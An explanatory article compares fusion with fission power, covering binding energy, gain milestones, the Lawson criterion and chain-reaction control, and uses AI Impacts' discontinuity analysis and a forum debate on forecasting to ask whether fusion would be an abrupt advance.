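# Fusion power compared with fission, and why fusion forecasts have slipped

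## What fission, fusion and a working fusion plant are

Nuclear fission splits a heavy atomic nucleus, such as uranium-235, into lighter ones, while nuclear fusion joins light nuclei, such as those of hydrogen, into a heavier one. A single reaction of either kind releases millions of times more energy than burning one carbon atom. Fission has supplied commercial electricity since the 1950s and now does so at hundreds of sites. Fusion powers the Sun, and physicists have been trying since the 1950s to build a fusion machine that could supply an electricity grid, but none exists yet.

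### Why splitting and joining both release energy

A nucleus is made of protons and neutrons, together called nucleons, and has slightly less mass than the same nucleons have apart. By Einstein's equation E = mc², the missing mass corresponds to the nucleus's binding energy, which is the energy needed to separate it into its nucleons. Assembling the nucleus releases the same amount. Any reaction that leaves nucleons more tightly bound therefore releases energy, whether it joins nuclei or splits them.

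How tightly a nucleus holds together depends on its size, because two opposing forces act inside it. The strong nuclear force attracts each nucleon only to its close neighbours. The electric repulsion between protons is weaker at short range but acts across the whole nucleus. Adding a nucleon to a small nucleus adds more attraction than repulsion, so the binding energy per nucleon rises with size. In a large nucleus, an added proton still attracts only its neighbours but repels every other proton, so the binding energy per nucleon falls as the nucleus grows.

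A graph of binding energy per nucleon against nucleus size is therefore shaped like a hill. The top is near iron, at about 8.8 million electronvolts (MeV, the usual energy unit for single nuclei) per nucleon, according to Nave's *Nuclear Binding Energy*. The light side is steep, with a separate small peak at helium, and the heavy side slopes gently down to uranium. Fusion moves nucleons up the light side, and fission moves them up the heavy side.

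The energy released by a single reaction is the total binding energy of the products minus that of the original nuclei. *Figure 22 Change in Binding Energy for Typical Fission*, from a US Department of Energy handbook, shows uranium-235, with a binding energy of 7.6 MeV per nucleon, splitting into rubidium-93 at 8.7 and caesium-140 at 8.4. Multiplying each figure by the number of nucleons gives a total of 1,786 MeV before the split and 1,985 MeV after it, so the reaction releases about 200 MeV. Fusion can join the two heavy forms of hydrogen, deuterium (one proton, one neutron) and tritium (one proton, two neutrons), whose total binding energies are 2.2 and 8.5 MeV. The helium nucleus they form has 28.3 MeV, so the reaction releases 17.6 MeV.

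One fission therefore releases about eleven times as much energy as one fusion. But fission involves 236 nucleons, counting the neutron that triggers it, while fusion involves five, so fusion releases about four times as much energy per unit of mass. Tammy Ma, who directs the fusion institute at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, gave a range of three to six times at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026).

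### Fuel, plasma and two ways to hold it

A neutron has no electric charge, so it can enter a uranium nucleus and split it at ordinary temperatures. Hydrogen nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they fuse only if they collide very fast. In practice, the fuel must be extremely hot. A mixture of deuterium and tritium (D-T) needs the lowest temperature, which *Nuclear fusion* (Windridge, 2018) puts at about 150 million °C. At such temperatures, electrons separate from their nuclei and the gas becomes a plasma.

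Deuterium is plentiful in water. Tritium is radioactive and scarce in nature, so a plant has to make its own, using neutrons from the reaction. Of the 17.6 MeV the reaction releases, the helium nucleus carries 3.5 and the neutron carries 14.1. Because the neutron has no charge, it leaves the plasma and enters the breeding blanket, a surrounding layer that contains lithium. There it gives up its energy as heat, which can raise steam for a turbine, and it can turn a lithium atom into helium and tritium. The charged helium nucleus, if it stays in the plasma long enough, passes its energy to the fuel and helps keep it hot.

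No solid container can hold a plasma at 150 million °C. Magnetic confinement works because charged particles follow magnetic field lines. Its best-performing machine is the tokamak, a ring-shaped vacuum vessel with magnet coils wrapped around it. As Windridge describes it, the coils produce a field that runs around the ring, and a current through the plasma adds another at right angles to it, which stops particles from drifting outwards. Radio waves or beams of neutral particles heat the plasma.

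Inertial confinement compresses a fuel pellet so fast that the pellet fuses before it can fly apart, so the method needs no container. At Livermore's National Ignition Facility (NIF), the world's most energetic laser heats the inside of a small metal can, usually gold, filling it with X-rays. The X-rays blast away the outer surface of a fuel capsule inside, and the recoil drives the rest of the capsule inward, compressing the fuel. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Kim Budil, the laboratory's director, called this "hot and fast" fusion and the tokamak's method "low and slow". The tokamak's plasma is far less dense but lasts far longer. Researchers compare such different machines by the triple product, which is the plasma's density times its temperature times how long it keeps its energy.

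### From first plasma to a competitive plant

Laboratories and companies announce fusion milestones that differ greatly in importance, and news reports tend not to distinguish between them. The six that matter most are first plasma, scientific gain above 1, ignition, net electricity, reliable operation and competitive cost.

First plasma is the first time a machine produces plasma, usually at low power and with no significant fusion. It shows that the vacuum vessel, magnets, power supplies and fuel injection work together, but not how well the machine will hold heat at full power. Shankland (2026), in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, calls first plasma "a kind of training wheels mode". CFS is Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a US company whose tokamak, SPARC, was due to start "in coming months" as of August 2026. After first plasma, the company plans to raise the power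 gradually over many pulses.

Scientific gain, written Q, is the fusion energy released divided by the heating energy delivered to the fuel. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, measure the delivered energy at the edge of the plasma or the laser target, so it includes energy the fuel fails to absorb. Counting only the absorbed energy gives a larger number, the fuel gain. The two figures are nearly equal in a tokamak, where the fuel absorbs about 90% of the heating, but they can differ greatly in laser fusion. Wurzel and Hsu (2025), in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, report that the OMEGA laser at the University of Rochester achieved a fuel gain above 1, measured against the energy in the hot centre of the pellet, in a campaign whose scientific gain was 0.02.

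A scientific gain above 1 proves that researchers have solved much but not all of the plasma physics. NIF passed that mark on 5 December 2022 and was still the only machine to have done so in August 2026. Scientific gain doesn't count the electricity that runs the laser or the heating system. Wurzel and Hsu expect the laser in a power plant to turn about 10% of its electricity into light. At that efficiency, even NIF's gain of 4.13, reached in April 2025, would return only about 0.4 units of fusion energy for each unit of electricity. Wurzel and Hsu reserve the comparison with the Wright brothers' first flight at Kitty Hawk until this ratio reaches 1.

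Ignition has more than one meaning. In a tokamak, it is the point at which heat from the helium nuclei replaces all the heat the plasma loses. Operators could then switch off the outside heating, and the gain (Q), which is fusion power divided by outside heating power, would be infinite. No tokamak has reached ignition, and a tokamak power plant may not need to. ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France, has a stated goal of Q = 10. At that gain, the helium, which carries a fifth of the fusion energy, would supply two-thirds of the plasma's heat, and outside heating would supply the rest.

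Laser fusion has a lower standard for ignition. A 1997 review by the US National Academies defined it as getting more fusion energy out than the laser puts in, a scientific gain above 1. Budil used the word in that sense. Specialists also have a physical definition, under which a hot spot at the centre of the pellet heats itself strongly enough to start a burn that spreads through the colder fuel around it. According to Wurzel and Hsu, NIF met the physical definition on 8 August 2021, with a gain of about 0.7, and the National Academies' definition sixteen months later. A forecast of "ignition at NIF" can therefore reasonably be said to have come true on either date.

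Under any of these definitions, ignition describes only how the fuel performs, not the equipment around it. Laser plants probably need ignition, because in NIF's method less than 1% of the laser energy ends up as heat in the hot spot, and only a burn that spreads through the fuel can release enough energy to make up for the rest.

Net electricity is what a plant has left to sell after it has supplied all its own needs. Wurzel and Hsu connect it to scientific gain with a short formula:

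$$Q_{\text{eng}} = \eta_{\text{elec}}\,\eta_E\,(Q + 1) - 1$$

Here $Q_{\text{eng}}$, the engineering gain, is the power sent to the grid divided by the power fed back to run the plasma. $\eta_E$ is the share of that feedback power that heats the fuel, and $\eta_{\text{elec}}$ is the share of the plant's heat that becomes electricity, about 0.4 with an ordinary steam turbine. The "+ 1" accounts for the heating energy, which comes back out as heat along with the fusion energy.

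The plant breaks even when $Q_{\text{eng}}$ is zero. With Wurzel and Hsu's typical values of $\eta_E$, 0.7 for magnetic machines and 0.1 for lasers, a tokamak breaks even at a scientific gain of about 2.6 and a laser plant at about 24. A real plant also has to run coolant pumps and other equipment, so it needs a somewhat higher gain. Wurzel and Hsu estimate that a practical tokamak plant needs a gain of at least about 20 and a practical laser plant at least about 100. At those gains, a plant would sell roughly three units of electricity for every unit it feeds back.

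The same formula shows that the steps need not come in order. A machine that recovered 95% of its output as electricity and reused it at 90% efficiency could deliver net power at Q = 0.5, without reaching scientific breakeven. A steam plant using D-T fuel is much less efficient than that. Some designs aim for such high efficiencies with other fuels, such as deuterium and helium-3, which release almost all their energy in charged particles.

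Producing net electricity, even for a minute, would prove that the whole chain works, from plasma to turbine to grid, but a power station has to run for most of the year. By May 2025, NIF had fired eight shots with a gain above 1 in about two and a half years. A laser plant that used pulses of the same size, about two million joules, and reached a gain of 100 would have to fire about twelve times a second, day and night, to generate 1,000 megawatts of electricity. In a tokamak plant, the inner parts must withstand the neutrons or be quick to replace, and the blanket must keep up the supply of tritium even though each reaction uses one tritium nucleus and provides only one neutron to make another. Months of steady output would show whether a plant is reliable, but not whether anyone can afford to build another.

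Competitive cost is the hardest step to judge in advance because it depends on the price of every other source of power at the time. Wurzel and Hsu treat energy gain, economics and social acceptance as equally important axes of progress, and warn against giving any of them too much or too little weight. Investors seem to agree, since most private fusion companies have chosen approaches with lower measured performance than the tokamak or the laser because they expect them to lead to cheaper or more acceptable plants. The approach that holds the record for energy gain may therefore not be the first to produce power at a profit.

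Many announcements don't correspond to any of the six steps. In August 2026 Fuse Energy Technologies, a California company, reported 1.27 trillion neutrons from a single shot, which it described as the highest yield by any commercial fusion company (Proctor, 2026, *Fuse Touts 'Highest' Neutron Yield by Any Fusion Company*). Even if every neutron came from a D-T reaction, the shot released less than four joules of fusion energy, compared with about eight million joules from NIF's best shot. A neutron count can be a fair measure of progress for one type of machine, but gain can't be calculated from it without knowing how much energy went in.

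### Two questions about fusion

Supporters often present fusion as a break with fission, which is a stronger claim than saying it is better. The binding-energy figures show that fission releases far more energy per reaction, while fusion releases more per kilogram of fuel. Neither figure gives the price of a kilowatt-hour, the amount of radioactive waste or the harm an accident could do, so each of these needs its own comparison.

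The other question is what fusion's many missed forecasts, the source of what Windridge in 2018 called the "old stigma of fusion being always 30 years away", imply for new ones. The answer depends partly on why they were wrong. John Nuckolls, the Livermore physicist who proposed laser fusion in the 1960s, calculated that it would take about 1,000 joules of laser energy. It took two million, because the physics was much harder than expected from the simple models of the day. Paul Thomas, who worked on the JET tokamak in Britain, was among those who expected in 1988 that the next generation of experiments would reach ignition. Thirty years later he told Windridge that people had underestimated the scale of the work and the difficulty of getting it funded. If physics caused most of the delay, better models and the results from NIF and the tokamaks should make new forecasts more accurate. Delays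 caused by the size and cost of the machines are likely to recur wherever the machines are still large and expensive.

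## What counts as a discontinuous advance: the record of past technologies

To show that a technology broke with the past, one has to choose a measure, such as speed or cost, and work out how fast it was already improving. Between 2015 and 2020, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of artificial intelligence, did this for a range of past technologies to learn whether AI was likely to advance in sudden jumps. The same method can be applied to fusion, with some difficulty.

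### How to measure a jump

AI Impacts expresses a jump, which it calls a discontinuity, as the number of years by which it put a measure ahead of its earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an invented example. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new machine now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units is worth 100 years of progress at the old rate. Only five years have passed, so the machine is 95 years ahead of the trend. In symbols, the size of the jump in years is

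$$D = \frac{x_{\text{new}} - x_{\text{old}}}{r} - (t_{\text{new}} - t_{\text{old}})$$

where $x$ is the value of the measure, $t$ is the date and $r$ is the average yearly gain before the old record. If the measure had been growing by a steady percentage, the same formula works with the logarithm of $x$.

Jumps of 10 to 100 years count as moderate and longer ones as large. A jump is "robust" if a researcher judges that the new point lies clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. The formula subtracts the years that have passed, so if a measure stands still for a century and then makes a century's expected progress in a day, the jump is zero.

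The size of a discontinuity can depend heavily on which curve the researcher draws through the earlier points. The SS *Great Eastern*, a steamship of 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of British warships. But warships had been growing faster than exponentially, and the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead of a curve that allows for this.

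In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) reported results for 37 trends. Ten events produced large robust jumps in at least one trend, and five more produced moderate robust ones. Another 48 events were at least ten years ahead of the best-guess trend, but the earlier record was too irregular for that to be remarkable. Grace warned that much of the data was somewhat unreliable and that the method involved many judgments, but expected the broad outlines to be correct.

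These numbers overstate how common jumps are, because the researchers went looking for them, starting from about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the project's main page, found a large, robust jump in 32% of 38 trends and treats this as a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate survey of 50 technologies, found big jumps in 12 and estimated that about four (8%) would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. On either figure, large jumps happen but are uncommon, so anyone who expects one from fusion needs a reason specific to fusion.

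### Nuclear weapons: more power per kilogram, but not per dollar

The largest jump with an obvious connection to fusion is the atomic bomb. A standard measure of an explosive is how many kilograms of TNT it takes to match one kilogram of it. By Grace's account, this figure rose from about 0.5 to about 2 over roughly a thousand years, doubling every five centuries. In 1945 the atomic bomb raised it to about 4,500, or eleven more doublings, which would have taken some 5,500 years at the old pace. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, using more detailed data, puts the jump at about 7,000 years. The choice of curve matters much less here than for the *Great Eastern*. With a linear trend, or with early gunpowder left out, the jump still equals more than 3,000 years of progress.

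The first atomic bombs cost more than conventional explosives for the same energy. The United States had made nine by the end of its 1946 tests, each equivalent to about 20,000 tons of TNT. Dividing the $20 billion cost of the Manhattan Project (in 2014 dollars) among them gives about $111,000 per ton of TNT equivalent. Making one more bomb cost about $16,800 per ton, compared with about $10,400 for TNT and about $5,600 for the same energy from ammonium nitrate, another common explosive.

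AI Impacts concludes that the atomic bomb was not clearly an advance in explosive power per dollar, and calls the evidence weak. The prices for conventional bombs cover only the explosive material. The estimated cost of one more atomic bomb comes from an anecdote in which an admiral asked a pilot whether he knew what his bomb had cost. A clear saving appears much later, in a US plan reported in 2013 to spend $60 billion on 3,000 weapons, or very roughly $400 per ton of TNT equivalent.

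The atomic bomb was such a large jump in explosive power because nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, and no usable source of energy lies between the two. Many people attribute the bomb's suddenness to critical mass, the amount of material needed to sustain a chain reaction, but Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, argued that this explains very little of it. Scientists discovered fission only in 1938. Even if they had built a series of steadily stronger bombs from then until 1945, explosives would have advanced by about a thousand years' worth of progress each year.

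Fission reactors have already made the move from chemical to nuclear energy. Fusion yields four times as much energy per kilogram as uranium, a small gain compared with that of the atomic bomb, which was more than two thousand times as powerful per kilogram as the best earlier explosive. A fusion power station would therefore not be a jump as large as the one in 1945. Even if it yielded more energy per kilogram of fuel, the bomb's history gives no reason to expect that energy would also become cheaper.

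### The Atlantic crossing: gradual progress and a threshold

Until 1919, ships held the speed record for crossing the Atlantic, and it rose gradually. In June of that year, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew non-stop from Newfoundland to Ireland in a modified bomber, averaging 106 knots, about four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* calculates that the jump equalled 351 years of progress at the previous rate, though the group did not verify the records it collected.

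Aircraft speeds rose gradually. The world airspeed record shows only one jump of more than ten years' progress between 1903 and 1976, in 1956. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909. Grace calculates that if it could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But it could fly only a few hundred feet, and the crossing required about 1,600 miles. Aircraft became faster for sixteen years without affecting the Atlantic record, so when their range was finally long enough, the record reflected all of that progress at once.

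An observer could have foreseen a jump of this kind, as Grace points out about the intercontinental missile. In 1957 the missile raised the speed of a military payload across the Atlantic by about 500 years' worth of progress. An unpowered projectile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. Rockets were gaining speed faster than aircraft, so anyone following both trends could have predicted that the first rocket to cross an ocean would be much faster than any aircraft.

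A technology can also break a record long before it takes over a market. According to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Evolution of Powered Transatlantic Passenger Modes*, companies began to abandon liner services only in the 1950s, more than thirty years after Alcock and Brown's flight. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, is a more extreme case. It took 16 hours to transmit 98 words, so a ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The cable failed after about a month, and the next working one took eight years, mostly because the project lacked support.

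In each of these cases, a closely related measure shows no clear jump:

| Development | Measure that jumped | Size of jump | Related measure with no clear jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | About 7,000 years | Explosive power per dollar |
| Non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Passenger speed across the Atlantic | 351 years | World airspeed record |
| Transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a 140-character message across the Atlantic | 2,085 years | Data rate multiplied by distance, for all telecommunications |

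### Fusion and the problem of starting from zero

Fusion has more in common with the aircraft than with the atomic bomb. Researchers can raise a machine's gain for decades while it still produces no electricity to sell. Once the gain is high enough for a plant to generate more electricity than it uses, it can sell the surplus, just as aircraft could cross the ocean once they had enough range.

The resemblance is limited, though, because power stations compete mainly on price. The jump of 1919 was large because aircraft were already much faster than ships by the time they could compete, and the record measured speed. A fusion plant that covers its own electricity needs won't necessarily produce cheap electricity, and the first one could easily be the most expensive generator on its grid. It would still be a remarkable machine, but it wouldn't set a record for low electricity prices.

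On a chart of net electricity from fusion, the same plant would look like an infinite jump. Every earlier value is zero, so the past rate of progress, $r$, is also zero, and the formula divides by $r$. AI Impacts avoids this by not assessing any point with fewer than two earlier ones. The rule is sensible, because without it the first example of anything would count as an infinite improvement.

One way round the problem is to use a measure that already had values before the first success. The engineering gain from the previous section is suitable, because it can be negative. It is −1 when a plant gets back none of the electricity it uses and 0 when it breaks even. NIF's record scientific gain of 4.13, with the laser and turbine efficiencies assumed earlier, corresponds to

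$$0.4 \times 0.1 \times (4.13 + 1) - 1 \approx -0.8$$

Such a plant would generate about a fifth of the electricity it uses. Further improvements would raise its net output to zero and then above it, and the first sale of electricity would continue an existing trend.

Another way to judge whether fusion is a discontinuous advance is to compare it with its competitors on a measure such as the cost of low-carbon electricity. Fusion would then set a new record only when it beat the best alternative. This comparison is less useful than engineering gain for judging technical progress, but more useful for judging whether buyers should care.

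### New line of descent or jump in performance

Fusion served as an example in a late 2021 argument on the forum LessWrong, in which the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about how abruptly AI would advance. Christiano expected few giant jumps in any field where many people were already making steady progress. He added that many people usually work in a field if it is worth a lot of money. He expected exceptions to both claims.

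In the forum's comments, a critic, apparently the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy, objected that the number of people working on a technology depends on how one defines the field. When the Wright brothers began, many people were working on flight if balloons and airships count, but few were working on heavier-than-air machines. Christiano replied that the same argument would apply to fusion reactors, solar panels, rockets and semiconductors, so if it were right, abrupt and unpredictable advances should be common in the history of such technologies. The critic did not accept fusion, solar panels or semiconductors as counterexamples, because somebody invented each of them at some point and none evolved gradually out of a completely different technology.

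A new idea needs much detailed work before it becomes useful, so its first version is often only slightly better than what people already have, and Kosoy did not claim otherwise. The bigger change is in how fast the technology improves afterwards.

Christiano answered that this definition of "discontinuity" seemed broadly compatible with his own expectations, but he disagreed about the starting point. In his view, a new technology is usually worse than the old one at first and needs work to catch up. In a small field, nobody may notice the new technology until it has caught up, but in a large field people invest heavily well before then, so observers have two continuous curves and plenty of data before they cross. He thought this was true of solar power and fusion.

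The tokamak did not develop from an earlier kind of power station through small improvements. Fusion machines have been worse than existing power stations at supplying electricity, but they have improved and may one day overtake them. Kosoy and Christiano could agree on every fact about fusion and still classify it differently. Kosoy would call it discontinuous because it has a separate origin, while Christiano would call it continuous because its performance rises without a sudden jump. Supporters who describe fusion as a break with fission are right if they mean its origin, but a separate origin doesn't imply a jump in performance.

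Disagreement remained about how far ahead technological progress can be forecast. Kosoy proposed tracking a technology through stages of maturity: theoretical idea, proof of concept, beating the best rival in the laboratory, and commercial product. A technology may lead its rivals at one stage and be uncompetitive at the next. On this view, progress over the coming year is fairly predictable, but a new technology could still invalidate a forecast for the coming decade.

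Superconductors, which carry current without resistance when they are cold enough, show how long it can take for a discovery to become useful. In 1987 a new ceramic raised the highest known temperature for superconductivity to above 90 kelvin, a jump equal to 140 years of progress at the previous rate. But early high-temperature superconductors were mostly brittle specks. According to *Racing Towards Fusion and AI* (Heninger, 2025), a tape strong enough for building large magnets arrived only in 2018. It allowed magnetic fields twice as strong as those planned for ITER, which reduces the necessary volume of a reactor by a factor of eight. Someone forecasting fusion in 2010 could have known about the material for more than twenty years without knowing when it would be usable in reactor magnets.

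Secrecy can also make steady progress look sudden. Christiano acknowledged that when a large private project releases no results for some time, outsiders may see a leap where its staff saw steady progress. Heninger, who worked in fusion before moving to AI policy, distinguishes companies that publish as scientists usually do from those that treat their results as trade secrets. An announcement from a secretive company may be surprising even if the progress behind it was continuous. For fusion as a whole, though, progress has been public for decades. Since the 1950s, observers have expected fusion to reach the threshold but have been wrong about when.

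### A substitute or a larger supply of energy

A technology can become cheaper than its rivals and still change little else. A reader commenting on Heninger's article argued that fusion would be a substitute, replacing fossil fuels with something cleaner while doctors, teachers and farmers went on doing much the same work. Heninger replied that this will be true if fusion electricity costs about as much as other electricity, but that if it is much cheaper, people will find new uses for energy, as they did in the industrial revolution, when cheap and abundant energy helped most of the population leave farming. He thought it impossible to say which will happen, because nobody knows how costs will change between the first fusion plant and the thousandth.

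Another reader suggested assuming that fusion will follow an experience curve, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of plants doubles. Sabine's Newsletter reports an estimate of only 2–8% per doubling for fusion, compared with the 8–20% that forecasters often assume. After a thousand plants, or about ten doublings, a new plant would cost 82% as much as the first at a 2% rate, 43% at 8%, and 11% at 20%. Whether fusion enlarges the world's energy supply therefore depends on both how expensive the first plants are and how quickly builders learn.

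Even at the fastest of these rates, the change would probably be gradual. People have to design, license and build each plant, so the reader who proposed the experience curve expected the wider effects of cheap fusion to take decades. Fusion could eventually transform how people use energy without moving any measure of price or supply ten years ahead of its trend.

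## What nuclear physics says: energy, chain reactions and hot plasma

Fusion fuel releases four times as much energy per kilogram as uranium, but this matters less than how differently the two reactions start, keep going and stop. Those differences create different hazards and explain much of why fission produced electricity within thirteen years of its discovery, while fusion still has not.

### Energy per kilogram

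The 17.6 MeV from a D-T reaction comes from two nuclei with a combined mass of about 5 atomic mass units (one unit is roughly the mass of a proton or a neutron), and the 200 MeV from a uranium-235 fission comes from about 235 units. One MeV is 1.6 × 10⁻¹³ joules and one mass unit is 1.66 × 10⁻²⁷ kilograms, so the energy per kilogram is

$$\text{D-T:}\quad \frac{17.6 \times 1.6\times10^{-13}}{5 \times 1.66\times10^{-27}} \approx 3.4\times10^{14}\ \text{J/kg}$$

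$$\text{Uranium-235:}\quad \frac{200 \times 1.6\times10^{-13}}{235 \times 1.66\times10^{-27}} \approx 8.2\times10^{13}\ \text{J/kg}$$

A kilogram of good coal releases about 3 × 10⁷ joules when it burns. A large power station, producing 3,000 megawatts of heat and about 1,000 megawatts of electricity, would use these amounts of fuel:

| Fuel | Energy per kilogram (joules) | Fuel used per day |
|---|---|---|
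| Coal | 3 × 10⁷ | 8,600 tonnes |
| Uranium-235 | 8.2 × 10¹³ | 3.2 kg |
| Deuterium and tritium | 3.4 × 10¹⁴ | 0.8 kg |

Replacing coal with uranium-235 cuts fuel use by thousands of tonnes a day, and replacing uranium-235 with D-T fuel cuts it by another 2.4 kilograms a day. The first change doubles the energy per kilogram of fuel about 21 times, and the second doubles it twice.

Both nuclear figures count only the nuclei that react, leaving out the lithium that becomes tritium and the rest of the natural uranium. Even so, a fusion plant would use so little fuel that a further saving in weight would hardly affect its costs. The Livermore physicist Richard Post estimated in *Fusion* (1971) that deuterium would cost less than 1% as much as coal for the same energy. *Criteria for the economic viability of fusion power plants* (Whyte, Lo and colleagues, 2026) treats deuterium and lithium as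 free.

### How a chain reaction starts

A uranium-235 nucleus can split when it absorbs a neutron. *Atomic and Nuclear Physics*, a US Department of Energy training handbook, compares the nucleus to a drop of liquid. The extra neutron makes the drop wobble. If the wobble has enough energy, the drop stretches into a dumbbell, and electric repulsion pushes the two ends apart. Uranium-235 needs 6.5 MeV for this, and binding the neutron supplies 6.8 MeV, so even a neutron that is barely moving can split it. Uranium-238, which makes up about 99% of natural uranium, needs 7.0 MeV but gets 5.5 MeV from binding the neutron, so only a fast neutron can split it.

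Each fission also releases two or three new neutrons. The reaction sustains itself if, on average, one of them splits another nucleus. The multiplication factor, k, is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. If k is exactly 1, the reactor is critical, meaning it runs at constant power. If k is above 1, the power rises.

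Not every neutron causes a fission. As *Applications of Nuclear Physics* (2017) explains, the uranium may absorb a neutron without splitting, other materials may absorb it, or it may escape from the reactor. Escape depends on size, because fission produces neutrons throughout the fuel but they leave only through the surface. Doubling a reactor's dimensions multiplies its volume by eight and its surface by four, so a smaller share of the neutrons escapes. Adding more of the same fuel to a pile too small to sustain a chain reaction can therefore make it critical.

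Fission neutrons start with about 2 MeV, but slow neutrons are much better at splitting uranium-235. A reactor that runs on natural uranium therefore needs a moderator, a material whose light nuclei slow the neutrons down as they bounce off. In graphite this takes about 114 collisions. As a neutron slows, uranium-238 is likely to capture it at energies from about 6 to 200 electronvolts, according to DOE's *Nuclear Physics and Reactor Theory*. Designers avoid much of this loss by placing the uranium in separate lumps, so that the neutrons slow down mostly in the graphite between them.

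None of this requires heat. A reactor can become critical at room temperature and needs no outside source of energy to keep going.

### Controlling a reactor and cooling it afterwards

A chain reaction that starts so easily might seem impossible to control. More than 99% of fission neutrons emerge almost instantly, and in DOE's worked example each generation of these prompt neutrons lasts only 0.00005 seconds. The other 0.65% are delayed neutrons, which fission fragments release as they decay, on average 12.5 seconds later. The average time between generations is therefore

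$$0.9935 \times 0.00005 + 0.0065 \times 12.5 \approx 0.08\ \text{seconds}$$

If k rose to 1.001 with prompt neutrons alone, 20,000 generations would pass in a second and the power would grow several hundred million times. With the delayed neutrons, about 12 generations pass in a second and the power grows by roughly 1%, which gives operators and machinery time to respond. This protection lasts only while k stays below about 1.0065, because above that the prompt neutrons can multiply without the delayed ones. In many reactors, hotter fuel also slows the reaction, because uranium-238 captures more neutrons as the temperature rises.

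Operators stop the chain reaction by inserting rods of a material that absorbs neutrons, but this doesn't stop the heat. The fission fragments are radioactive, and about 7% of the energy from fission appears only as they decay. According to DOE's *Decay Heat* (1992), a reactor that was producing 1,000 megawatts of heat still produces about 70 megawatts just after shutdown. Its heat output falls to about 2% of the original power within an hour and 1% within a day. For the 3,000-megawatt plant in the table, 1% is 30 megawatts, enough to boil away about a thousand tonnes of water a day. The 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi happened because this heat wasn't removed, according to *Understanding the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident*, published by TEPCO, the plant's owner.

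Any reactor that splits uranium will produce decay heat, because the heat results directly from how fission works. Engineers can design better ways to remove it.

### Why fusion needs a hot plasma

Physicists produced fusion in the laboratory before they discovered fission. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (Chadwick, Hale and colleagues, 2023) traces the first observation to 1934, when a Cambridge team used an accelerator to fire deuterium nuclei at other deuterium nuclei. In 1938, the year fission was discovered, Arthur Ruhlig at the University of Michigan reported what were probably the first neutrons from deuterium-tritium (D-T) fusion. His beam made tritium nuclei in a target rich in deuterium, and a few of the tritium nuclei then fused with deuterium.

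Chadwick and colleagues cite a modern calculation that only about one in 20,000 of the tritium nuclei would have fused before slowing down. Each nucleus started with about 1.1 MeV, so the average fusion energy per nucleus was less than a thousandth of its starting energy. Accelerators can easily make nuclei fuse, but a beam striking a cold target loses nearly all its energy in collisions that heat the target without causing fusion.

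In a hot plasma, by contrast, the nuclei are already moving fast. A collision that doesn't lead to fusion passes energy from one particle to another but leaves it in the plasma, so the same nuclei can collide again and again. The plasma only has to hold its heat until enough of them have fused.

Plasma physicists usually give temperatures in thousands of electronvolts (keV), where 1 keV is about 11.6 million °C. The electric repulsion between deuterium and tritium nuclei forms a barrier of about 300 keV. A plasma at 10 keV, or about 116 million °C, can still produce plenty of fusion because some of its nuclei move much faster than average and because quantum mechanics allows nuclei to tunnel through a barrier they lack the energy to get over.

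D-T fuel also reacts far more readily because the combined nucleus happens to have an excited state at almost exactly the energy that the two nuclei bring to the collision. Egon Bretscher and Anthony French measured this effect at Los Alamos in 1945–46 and found the reaction about a hundred times as likely as one between two deuterium nuclei. Nobody could have predicted the effect without measuring it, according to Chadwick and colleagues, and it made fusion power on Earth a realistic aim.

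### Lawson's power balance

In 1955 John Lawson, a young British engineer, set out to calculate how hard fusion power would be to achieve. ITER's *Lawson's magic formula* says his colleagues were optimistic and he wanted to prove it to himself. He compared the energy a plasma gains with the energy it loses.

An evenly mixed deuterium-tritium plasma with $n$ electrons per cubic metre has $n/2$ deuterium nuclei and $n/2$ tritium nuclei in the same volume. If all these particles are at temperature $T$, each has an average energy of $\tfrac{3}{2}T$, so the $2n$ particles in a cubic metre hold $3nT$ of heat. The energy confinement time, $\tau_E$, is the time the plasma would take to lose that much heat at its current rate of loss, so each cubic metre loses $3nT/\tau_E$ every second.

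The number of fusion reactions per second is $\tfrac{1}{4}n^2\langle\sigma v\rangle$. Here $\langle\sigma v\rangle$, the reactivity, measures how readily the nuclei fuse, and it depends only on temperature. Each reaction leaves the helium nucleus's share of the energy, $\varepsilon_\alpha$ = 3.5 MeV, in the plasma. The plasma ignites when this heating matches the loss:

$$\frac{n^2}{4}\langle\sigma v\rangle\,\varepsilon_\alpha \;\ge\; \frac{3nT}{\tau_E}$$

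Rearranging this and multiplying both sides by $T$ gives the condition for the triple product:

$$nT\tau_E \;\ge\; \frac{12\,T^2}{\langle\sigma v\rangle\,\varepsilon_\alpha}$$

The right-hand side depends only on temperature. Wurzel and Hsu find that, including radiation losses, it is lowest at about 14 keV, or 160 million °C, where ignition requires a triple product of about 2.9 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³. With deuterium alone as the starting fuel, the lowest threshold is about 38 times as high.

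Post expected the plasma in a steadily running reactor to be about a hundred-thousandth as dense as air, or roughly 2.5 × 10²⁰ particles per cubic metre. At 14 keV, such a plasma would have to hold its heat for about 0.8 seconds. A plasma ten times as dense would need to hold its heat for only a tenth as long. Tokamaks and lasers can both work because density can be traded for time. Whyte and colleagues note that the values used in different fusion methods vary by a factor of about ten billion.

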